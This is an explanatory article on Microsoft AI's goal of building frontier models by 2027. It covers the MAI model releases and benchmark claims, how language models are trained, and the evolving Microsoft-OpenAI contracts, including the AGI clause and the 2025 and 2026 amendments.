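# Microsoft's plan to build its own frontier AI models by 2027

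## What did Suleyman say in April 2026, and what do the terms mean?

Microsoft AI is the Microsoft division that develops the company's own AI models, whose names start with MAI. In April 2026 its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, said the division aimed to match the best models in the world by 2027. Microsoft sells AI features across its software, most visibly the Copilot assistant, and has relied on models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to power them. If the division succeeded, Microsoft would have its own alternative to those models and to models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

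In an interview published on 2 April 2026, Suleyman said, "We must deliver the absolute frontier," and added, "Certainly by 2027, the objective is to really get to state-of-the-art" (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027*, 2026). According to Bloomberg, the aim covers models that take in or produce text, images and audio. Suleyman had already told Fortune (2025) in November 2025 that he wanted a team culture "focused on developing the absolute frontier", so the news in April was the date.

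Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, with Demis Hassabis, and later co-founded the start-up Inflection AI (Fortune, 2025). He joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI products. In March 2026, shortly before the interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, in charge of Copilot and left Suleyman to concentrate on building models. The superintelligence team, which Suleyman formed inside Microsoft AI in November 2025, trains the largest of these models. (Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, so the name describes a goal.) The team had about 350 members by April, according to the Financial Times' *Microsoft launches ‘mid-class’ AI model as compute limits bite*.

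### The models released the same day

Microsoft released three models on the day of the interview. MAI-Transcribe-1 turns speech into text, MAI-Voice-1 reads text aloud, and MAI-Image-2 makes pictures from written descriptions. Only the transcription model was new. GeekWire noted that the voice and image models already existed and that Microsoft was opening them to developers in general for the first time. None of the three was a large language model, the type used in ChatGPT and Claude to write and analyse text.

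Bloomberg reported Microsoft's claim that the transcription model had beaten rival products on 11 of 25 languages in a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. In two footnotes to the launch announcement, *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*, Suleyman (2026) explained that these are the 25 languages most used in Microsoft's products, and that the benchmark is FLEURS, a public collection of recorded sentences in many languages. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1 Model Card* (2026) gives the number of languages as 25 but lists only 24, from English to Vietnamese.

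FLEURS comparisons use the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Microsoft's model averaged 3.8 percent over the 25 languages, VentureBeat reported, or about one mistake in every 26 words. That was the lowest average among the products Microsoft compared.

The figure of 11 looks low beside that average because it counts only the languages in which the model beat every rival at once. By Microsoft's count, the model beat OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 in all 25 languages, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash in 22, and OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe and the voice company ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 in 15 each. *State of the Art Speech Recognition with MAI-Transcribe-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) lists the Google model as Flash-Lite. Microsoft could therefore call its model the most accurate in the world "across 25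 languages" even though a customer working in any of the other 14 might have done better with a rival. Microsoft ran all of these comparisons itself.

### How developers build a language model

Text is where Microsoft had furthest to go in April 2026, and any account of its progress there needs a few technical terms.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one when it came out in August 2025, but it no longer is, because newer models have overtaken it. MAI-Transcribe-1 would not be a frontier model even if it were the best transcriber in existence, because it only transcribes speech.

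Language models read and write tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. A model might split "unbelievable" into the tokens "un", "believ" and "able". Companies also bill by the token. Microsoft's starting price for MAI-Image-2 was $5 per million tokens of text input.

A language model uses arithmetic to turn the incoming tokens into a prediction, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. The equation of a straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters, a and b. Fitting the line to a set of points means changing a and b until the line runs close to the points. MAI-Thinking-1, a language model Microsoft released in June 2026, has about a trillion parameters, according to Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

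Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is the same kind of fitting on an enormous scale. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the training software calculates a penalty, normally the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 1.39. If the probability were 0.5, the penalty would be 0.69. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning, because all of them help it to predict the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

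The result is a base model, which continues text and is a poor assistant. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce "What is the capital of Spain?", because quiz questions on the web tend to come in lists.

Post-training is the work done after pretraining to make a base model useful. Developers can train the model further on sample conversations so that it learns to answer questions. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the outputs they want. This works especially well for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is the main method for producing reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1* describes the model of that name as a reasoning model. Developers once gained most by enlarging models and pretraining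 them on more data, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the improvement since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation when models are used. A company that wants to catch up therefore has to be good at both pretraining and post-training.

Larger models tend to predict better, but they need more computation to run, because in the simplest design every token passes through every parameter. A mixture of experts avoids much of that computation by dividing parts of the network into many blocks, called "experts", and adding a small gate that sends each token to only a few of them. The gate learns where to send tokens during training, so nobody assigns experts to subjects such as law or French. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 35 billion of its trillion parameters, or 3.5 percent, for any one token. It therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as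 a far smaller model, although the computers still have to hold all trillion parameters in memory. *Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models* (2026) begins its short history of the idea in 1991, long before today's language models.

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data. GPT-5, for example, processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Someone who speaks to such a product and gets a picture back cannot easily tell whether one model or several handled the request.

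### What Suleyman left undefined

"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and so could Bloomberg's paraphrase, "by next year". Suleyman's other remarks that day favour the later reading, so the end of 2027 seems the fairest deadline to hold him to. He told the Financial Times that Microsoft could not yet build models "in the very largest scale" and would have the computing power to do so "later this year". If the chips arrived in the second half of 2026, weeks or months of pretraining, followed by post-training, would leave almost no time to spare before 2027. In the same conversation he spoke of making Microsoft self-sufficient in AI over "the next two or three years" and of reaching the state of the art "over the next few years". He also told VentureBeat that Nadella had just shown the team a roadmap for the next "2, 3, 4 years", which would run as late as 2030. The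 date he gave Bloomberg, which he called an objective, was the most ambitious of these.

He did not name a benchmark either. "State of the art" means the best result so far on a particular measure, and a company's standing can vary greatly between measures. Suleyman described Microsoft to VentureBeat as "a top three lab just under OpenAI and Gemini", and to the Financial Times as "competing in the mid-class range". These descriptions can both be true if they refer to different tasks. MAI-Image-2 had entered the image rankings of Arena.ai, a site that compares models by users' votes, as one of the top three model families. The Financial Times judged that Microsoft trailed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in coding and text generation. Standings can also vary between tests of the same narrow skill. When Microsoft replaced its transcription model in June 2026, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5*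 (2026) claimed the state of the art on FLEURS but third place on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

The standard also moves, so a model that equalled the best of April 2026 would be well behind by the end of 2027. "Absolute frontier" seems to rule out counting that as success. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* that by December 2026 Suleyman was saying Microsoft was deliberately "two months behind, maybe three months behind" that frontier.

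It is also unclear whether he meant one multimodal model or a family of separate ones, though the evidence suggests a family. When VentureBeat asked whether Microsoft would build a language model to compete with OpenAI's best, Suleyman promised "state of the art models across all modalities", in the plural. Two months later, in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) announced "a family of seven new models", with separate models for tasks such as reasoning, transcription and image editing. But he has not ruled out combining them. In an interview covered by eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he described these capabilities as components for building more advanced systems.

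The difference between a family of models and a single multimodal model affects how to judge whether Microsoft has met its target. With a family, Microsoft can reach the top in one kind of data at a time, and some kinds take far fewer resources than others. Suleyman told VentureBeat that ten people had built the audio model. A single model would have to compete on text, images and audio together. But a family that covers "all modalities" still needs a language model as good as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in April 2026 Microsoft did not yet have the computing power to train one at the largest scale.

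## How did Microsoft come to depend on OpenAI's models?

Microsoft was short of computing power for its own models partly because it had spent years building supercomputers for OpenAI. It could not build one for itself as well as one for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Nadella testified at the trial in May 2026 that this meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and outsourcing much of the development of Microsoft's core technology.

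### The first billion

Microsoft's leaders had not always wanted the deal. About a year and a half before they invested, Nadella wrote in an email that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, feared that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff", according to TechCentral.ie. Amazon is Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing, which means renting out computers in data centres.

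By June 2019 Scott was more worried about Google. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange that later became a court exhibit, discusses how far Microsoft had fallen behind. Scott's example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train a copy because its computing systems were inadequate. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft began, so it had a year to put BERT into its products and start on something larger. Google Search had also just improved by ten percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked.

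Scott admitted he had dismissed OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, while they were competing to build game-playing programs. He changed his mind when they applied the same computing systems to language. Microsoft had good researchers, he wrote, but its core deep learning teams were very small, and it was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and copied in the chief financial officer, Amy Hood.

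Six weeks later Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The two companies would jointly build supercomputing technology for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for turning new AI technology into products. These terms addressed the weakness Scott had described, because Microsoft would have to learn to build very large training systems for OpenAI and would gain access to the resulting models.

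Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and in 2023 agreed to invest $10 billion more, bringing its total commitment to the $13 billion cited in most accounts of the partnership (Quartz (2026) gives the three amounts). It first disclosed the total in its accounts for the quarter that ended in September 2024, as GeekWire reported at the time. A year later it had paid $11.6 billion of it, according to the filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter behind corporate and financial jargon*.

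Before he agreed to the largest payment, Nadella wrote in an internal email of April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Musk's lawyer produced the email at the trial. IBM had chosen Microsoft's operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s. Other manufacturers soon copied the computer but had to buy the software from Microsoft, whose business became the more valuable one. Nadella testified that he therefore wanted Microsoft to have access to the intellectual property from the partnership and to keep building its own knowledge. He also called the investment a "one-way door".

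### Who supplied what

Microsoft began to get models in return in September 2020, when OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to it for use in Microsoft's products. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as the Google model that Microsoft had struggled to copy. Other companies could still use GPT-3 by sending requests to OpenAI's servers.

The division of labour was clear by January 2023, when the companies announced Microsoft's third investment in OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) said it would build more supercomputers for OpenAI's research, run all of OpenAI's services on Azure, and put OpenAI's models into its consumer and business products. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing hardware, because it trained all its models on systems the two companies had built together on Azure (OpenAI, 2023).

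For example, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in early 2023 relied on an OpenAI model to write its replies. When someone asked a question, Microsoft's software searched the web and sent the question to the model with text from the results. The software then displayed the model's reply with links to the sources. Microsoft also supplied the computers that ran the system.

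For the first five weeks, Microsoft did not reveal which model Bing was using. On the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using an early version of it all along. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, presented this as an advantage because Bing would improve whenever OpenAI updated its models, GeekWire reported. But Microsoft also had to wait for OpenAI whenever it wanted a model that reasoned or wrote much better.

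Microsoft also used OpenAI's technology in other products, including GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, and Microsoft Designer, a graphics program. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and the other Office programs, used GPT-4 from its announcement in 2023, according to VOI's *Microsoft Develops AI Model To Compete With OpenAI, Copilot Trial*. Microsoft also sold direct access to the models through its Azure OpenAI Service, which other companies used to build their own applications. If OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals, Microsoft would have had weaker products in search, office software, programming tools and cloud computing.

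The deal still looked good for a while. Microsoft "leapt ahead of competitors" by funding OpenAI early and used the models to speed up the growth of its cloud business, Semafor wrote in June 2026. Microsoft probably could not have moved so fast alone. Four years before the new Bing, it had needed six months to copy a published model five hundred times smaller than GPT-3. But relying on OpenAI later became a disadvantage, because a company that builds products on another's models gets little practice in training its own.

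### Microsoft's own models before 2024

Microsoft did train language models in these years. In 2021, researchers at Microsoft and Nvidia presented Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. But a model's quality depends on more than its size, and Microsoft went on to build its assistants around OpenAI's models.

Microsoft's best-known models of its own were the Phi family, which were small by design. Its researchers wanted to find out how much a small model could learn from unusually clean data. Phi-1, from 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and wrote Python code. The researchers trained it on code selected for its educational value and on textbooks and exercises they generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

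Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. It saves effort because the stronger model, the teacher, has already condensed a great deal of text into clear explanations and worked answers. A smaller model trained this way can still outperform its teacher at some tasks. When Microsoft's researchers published phi-4 in December 2024, they wrote that earlier Phi models had largely distilled GPT-4, and reported that the new one, with 14 billion parameters, beat its teacher on some tests of science and mathematics. It was much worse at recalling facts, because a small model has less room to store them.

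Phi was useful for customers who wanted a model that was cheap or small enough to run on a laptop. It could not replace GPT-4 in a general assistant, which has to handle whatever people ask. Switching to Phi would not have ended the dependence on OpenAI either, because Microsoft used OpenAI's models to produce much of Phi's training data.

### The Inflection hiring

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and much of their staff from Inflection AI, which had been developing its own models in competition with OpenAI. This gave Microsoft people who had trained large models from scratch. A Fortune headline called the deal "the most important non-acquisition in AI" (Robison, 2024). Microsoft did not buy Inflection, which continued under a new chief executive with a different business model.

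Accounts differ on how many Inflection employees moved to Microsoft. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024), Nadella told employees that "several members" of the Inflection team had chosen to join. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft appoints Inflection AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman to lead its consumer AI unit* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that most of the start-up's employees would do so. Nadella was writing on the day of the announcement, when some of them may not yet have decided.

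Nadella created Microsoft AI to work on "Copilot and our other consumer AI products and research", with Suleyman as chief executive and Simonyan as chief scientist. He moved the teams for Copilot, Bing and the Edge web browser into it, along with a group working on generative AI. Scott kept responsibility for AI strategy across the company. Nadella did not ask the new organization to replace OpenAI. In the same memo, he called OpenAI Microsoft's "most strategic and important partnership" and promised that Microsoft would keep building computing systems for OpenAI's models and products that use those models.

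Even if Nadella had wanted Suleyman to go much further at the time, the contract with OpenAI would have prevented it. The contract restricted Microsoft's own research and capped the size of the models it could train, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) later reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Suleyman's first job was therefore to make consumer products that people liked, mostly using models built by others.

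### The first MAI models

A year later Microsoft was looking for alternatives. *Microsoft creates in-house AI models it believes rival OpenAI's* (Day, 2025) reports that it had tested models from Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and Musk's xAI for possible use in Copilot. An unnamed person told Day that Microsoft's in-house MAI models had recently produced test results competitive with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The person gave no scores, and Microsoft had not released the models, so outsiders could not check the claim.

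One of the first models Microsoft published under the MAI name was largely another company's work. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the parameters of its reasoning model R1 free to download. Microsoft AI trained this 671-billion-parameter model further and released the result that spring as MAI-DS-R1. Systems Analysis Wiki's *MAI (Microsoft)* describes the additional training data as about 110,000 safety examples and 350,000 examples in various languages on subjects that the original model tended to block or treat with bias. In Microsoft's own test on blocked topics, the new version answered 99.3 percent of the questions, and it reasoned about as well as the original. The 99.3 percent may include answers that were wrong or slanted.

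With MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft showed that it could change how a strong model behaved. But DeepSeek had done the pretraining, which gave the model most of its knowledge and skill. Microsoft had replaced one outside supplier with another, but it now had a copy of the parameters and could keep using and changing them without DeepSeek's help.

On 28 August 2025 Microsoft AI, Suleyman's division, presented two models of its own. MAI-Voice-1 could generate a minute of speech in less than a second on a single chip, by Microsoft's measurement, and Copilot already used it to read out news summaries and podcasts. Microsoft AI did both the pretraining and the post-training of the second, a language model named MAI-1-preview, on about 15,000 Nvidia chips. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* called it "MAI's first foundation model trained end-to-end" (a foundation model is one that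 developers can adapt to many uses). Microsoft already had Phi and Megatron-Turing NLG, although some news reports called MAI-1-preview the company's first. It was, however, the first that Microsoft put forward as a possible replacement for OpenAI's models in Copilot.

In *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), "We have to be able to have the in-house expertise." He said MAI-1-preview was "punching way above its weight", and Microsoft claimed that both new models performed at the level of the world's best, but Albergotti thought the world was "unlikely to be blown away".

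The public ranking supported Albergotti. Microsoft had entered MAI-1-preview on LMArena, now called Arena.ai. Voters there choose between answers from two unnamed models, and the site turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. Pedchenko reports in *Microsoft is testing an entirely proprietary AI model* that MAI-1-preview ranked 13th among text models on launch day.

Thirteenth place does not measure how far behind the model was. On LMArena's chess-style scale, a model rated 100 points higher than another wins about 64 percent of the votes between them, and one rated 50 points higher wins 57 percent, so a model several places down the table may still win many of its contests. The site also ranks models rather than companies, and the largest developers had several entries each, so fewer than twelve companies were ahead of Microsoft. However, Microsoft had designed MAI-1-preview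 to follow instructions and help with everyday questions, which is much of what LMArena's visitors ask about, so it is very unlikely that the model ranked lower because the test did not suit it.

Microsoft planned to try its first in-house foundation model in Copilot for some text tasks over the following weeks and to keep using its partners' models. It had already added OpenAI to a list of its competitors. But the AI features in Bing, Windows 11 and other Microsoft products still ran mainly on OpenAI's models, according to CNBC reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Launches Public Testing of First In-House Foundation Model*.

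## What did Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI allow, and how did they change?

When Microsoft presented MAI-1-preview in August 2025, its contract with OpenAI still capped the size of the models it could train and barred it from trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people. A new agreement on 28 October 2025 lifted both restrictions, except for some models that use OpenAI's technology. Without that agreement, Suleyman could hardly have set a target for 2027. The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026, 25 days after his interview with Bloomberg. Those changes mostly concerned money and cloud computing, so they did not make the target possible, though the talks may have been under way when he announced the target.

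OpenAI announced the terms that applied from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and from April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about the earlier terms comes from press reports and Suleyman. Several terms refer to an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model over the internet.

| | Before 28 October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
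|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models | Until 2030; reports differ on whether AGI would have ended it sooner | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence? | Yes | Yes, until AGI | No |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20 percent of revenue | 20 percent, until a panel confirmed AGI | 20 percent through 2030, up to a cap (reportedly $38 billion) |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | A share of revenue | None |
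| Clouds OpenAI could use | Azure for its API; Microsoft had first refusal on new computing capacity | Azure for its API, with an exception for US national security customers; any cloud for other products and for computing capacity | Any, but products appear first on Azure |
| Could Microsoft pursue AGI itself? | No | Yes, with limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology | Yes; the announcement does not mention the limits |

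### What the old contract forbade

Nadella told the jury at the Musk trial that Microsoft's agreements gave it broad access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control over OpenAI, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* reports that Suleyman told Business Insider a clause also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently until 2030. The Wall Street Journal had already learned of the ban from unnamed sources, according to the news site The Decoder. Suleyman said the ban had confined Microsoft to smaller models and to post-training OpenAI's models for particular uses.

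The contract separately capped model size. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn, who report that the contract stated the cap in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations on a computer. They describe FLOPs as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, but a limit on training normally counts the total operations in a run.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion active parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ (six trillion trillion) operations. If that were the cap, a developer could double the number of active parameters only by halving the amount of text. Buying more chips would only let the developer reach the cap sooner.

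Suleyman did not say what the cap was. If Microsoft kept to the contract, MAI-1-preview was below it, so the cap still left room for a general language model. The cap probably also made the ban on AGI easier to enforce, because the two companies could work out the size of a training run from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without having to agree on what counted as AGI research.

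### How the AGI clause worked

Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026). The clause dates from Microsoft's first investment, in July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* traces its wording from then until 2026.

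The 2019 contract runs to 36 pages and became public as an exhibit in the Musk trial. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. This is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's charter, and it suits a mission statement better than a contract because it is imprecise. A model could write software better than most programmers and draft contracts better than most lawyers, but be unable to look after a patient or repair a boiler. Whether it outperformed people at "most" valuable work would depend on how work is divided into kinds and whether one counts jobs, hours or wages.

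OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Microsoft had built Copilot and much of its Azure business on OpenAI's models, so even the threat of a declaration could have helped OpenAI in a negotiation. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that a legal dispute was almost inevitable because the trigger was so vague and so much money was at stake.

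The companies had made the test more concrete in 2023. According to documents OpenAI gave its investors, it would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits totaled about $100 billion, The Information reported in December 2024. At that time OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft aimed for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

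The profit test still did not guarantee that Microsoft would get its money before it lost its rights. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's systems had to be capable of generating the profits but did not need to have done so. A forecast could therefore have been enough. Microsoft's protection was its right to approve how the profits were calculated. That right is hard to reconcile with Fortune's statement that OpenAI alone could decide, unless the contract contained more than one test.

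Reports also conflict on what Microsoft stood to lose. One source told The Information that Microsoft would receive everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. But when the companies renegotiated in 2025, Microsoft pressed for rights beyond 2030 and for the removal of the AGI clause. It would have had little reason to use its bargaining power to remove a clause that could not hurt it.

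### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft had plenty of bargaining power in 2025 because OpenAI needed its consent to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission that can also raise money from ordinary investors. Half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese group SoftBank depended on the change. OpenAI also wanted to pay Microsoft a smaller share of its revenue. The Decoder reported that one compromise under discussion was to replace "AGI" in the contract with "artificial superintelligence", which would have delayed the trigger.

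The companies kept the AGI clause but made it much less risky for Microsoft. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A finding of AGI would still have ended the exclusive licence, Azure's exclusive right to host the API and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, but Microsoft could have kept using the models.

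Neither company explained how it would choose the panel, and OpenAI declined to give The Verge details for its article *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded". The experts would still have had to decide whether it applied, and billions of dollars would have depended on their decision.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end sooner, when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI defined this research as the confidential methods used to develop its models, and included models meant only for internal use or research. Microsoft would keep its rights to the architecture of the other models, their weights (the parameter values that training produces) and the code for running and fine-tuning them. So in 2031 Microsoft could still run an OpenAI model in Copilot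 and adapt it to a new task, but it would have no right to see how OpenAI had trained that model or to obtain a stronger one that OpenAI kept for internal use.

The most important term for Suleyman's team allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI "alone or in partnership with third parties". Microsoft still faced one limit on training. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached, the models would be subject to "compute thresholds". OpenAI did not publish the thresholds but called them "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. Developers build larger systems every year, so a limit that was generous in October 2025 could be much tighter by the end of 2027. Microsoft could avoid the limit by training models without OpenAI's intellectual property.

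OpenAI gained more freedom too. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy computing power from anyone, though it also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. It could develop products with other companies. Products that customers used through an API had to run on Azure, but the others could run on any cloud. OpenAI could also release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, if they met certain capability criteria. Microsoft would have no rights to any consumer hardware OpenAI made.

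Nine days later Suleyman announced the superintelligence team. He has credited the October contract with freeing Microsoft ever since, even after the companies changed the contract again in April. In *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, a June 2026 interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder, he said the October contract was "crucially freeing us up to be able to pursue superintelligence independently". He had earlier told VentureBeat, in a remark that Gizmodo repeats, that Microsoft was "sort of set free from our contract with OpenAI". He also told the podcast that Microsoft had decided in early 2025, before it had this freedom, to pay for frontier models, and that the decision shaped its position in the contract talks.

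### Amazon and the April 2026 amendment

The October terms lasted six months. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon announced a partnership in which Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon would pay $15 billion first and the other $35 billion if OpenAI met certain conditions, according to Converge Digest. OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion over eight years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and to use two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's Trainium chips. AWS would become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

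The difficult part for Microsoft was a plan to build what OpenAI called a "Stateful Runtime Environment" on Bedrock, the AWS service for building AI applications. The October agreement gave Azure the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, which was stateless, meaning it kept no memory of earlier requests. Suppose a program asks for the capital of France and then asks how many people live there. With a stateless API, the program must resend the first question and its answer, because the model otherwise has no record of what "there" refers to. A stateful service stores the conversation for the program. The planned AWS service would also store which tools an agent could use and what each user had permission to do.

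On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the new deal did not change their October terms, including the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. Azure remained the exclusive host of stateless APIs, and Microsoft said this applied to any stateless requests from the Amazon partnership. Frontier would also stay on Azure, although AWS would distribute it. Microsoft would receive its usual share of what OpenAI earned through other cloud companies.

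This arrangement was fragile because an agent with a memory still has to send a model fresh text at every step, and engineers could reasonably disagree about whether each step counts as a stateless request. If it does, AWS would have had to send much of its new service's work to its main rival's data centres. The Information reported that Microsoft feared OpenAI's plans for AWS would break the Azure contract, and that this fear set off the April talks, which Altman and Nadella reportedly conducted themselves, according to The Decoder. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). OpenAI had a strong reason to settle, because Amazon's remaining $35 billion would lapse if its cloud partnership with OpenAI ended (newsletter article, *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*).

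The amendment of 27 April let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. They would still appear first on Azure, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a revenue share through 2030 at the same rate, up to a total the companies did not announce. Quartz (2026) gives the rate as 20 percent, citing a source who spoke to CNBC.

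These payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so the last large payment that had depended on AGI no longer did. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have stopped paying once the panel agreed that it had reached AGI. From April, such a finding would not affect the payments, and there was no exclusive licence left for it to end. Willison took the phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, as did Field in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*.

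Two smaller terms had also depended on AGI, and neither appears in the April announcement. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods was due to end at AGI or after 2030, and compute thresholds applied to models that use OpenAI's technology. The companies may have dropped these terms or left them unchanged. If the thresholds are still in force, they matter more to Microsoft's 2027 target than anything the companies announced in April.

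### Who gained in April

The argument that OpenAI gained most rests on the cap on its revenue-share payments to Microsoft. The Information later reported that the cap was $38 billion, and Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* says it could save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030. At a 20 percent share, OpenAI reaches the cap after $190 billion of sales. The estimate implies that without a cap OpenAI would have paid $135 billion, on sales of $675 billion by the end of 2030. The estimated saving therefore depends on a forecast of extremely fast growth, and the cap saves OpenAI nothing if it sells less than $190 billion.

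PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) forecasts that OpenAI will reach the cap around 2028, about two years before the payments were due to end. By its calculations, without the cap OpenAI could not cover its costs before its infrastructure spending peaks. OpenAI can now also sell through Amazon and Google to customers who would rather not move to Azure.

Others think Microsoft did well. It no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, and no panel can cut short the payments it receives. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, argues that customers increasingly want models from several suppliers. He says Microsoft can offer whichever models are best, while OpenAI "has to be the best of the best" to attract cloud companies. His colleague Wes Miller thinks the looser terms should also ease regulators' worries that Microsoft was locking customers in.

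Microsoft also needs OpenAI to be able to pay its bills. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for about $281 billion, or 45 percent, of the $625 billion in cloud orders that Microsoft had yet to fulfil. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. Most of that probably came from renting computers, because OpenAI would have needed $50 billion in sales that quarter for the revenue share alone to produce $10 billion. A cap on revenue-share payments may therefore be worth some lost income to Microsoft if it keeps OpenAI solvent.

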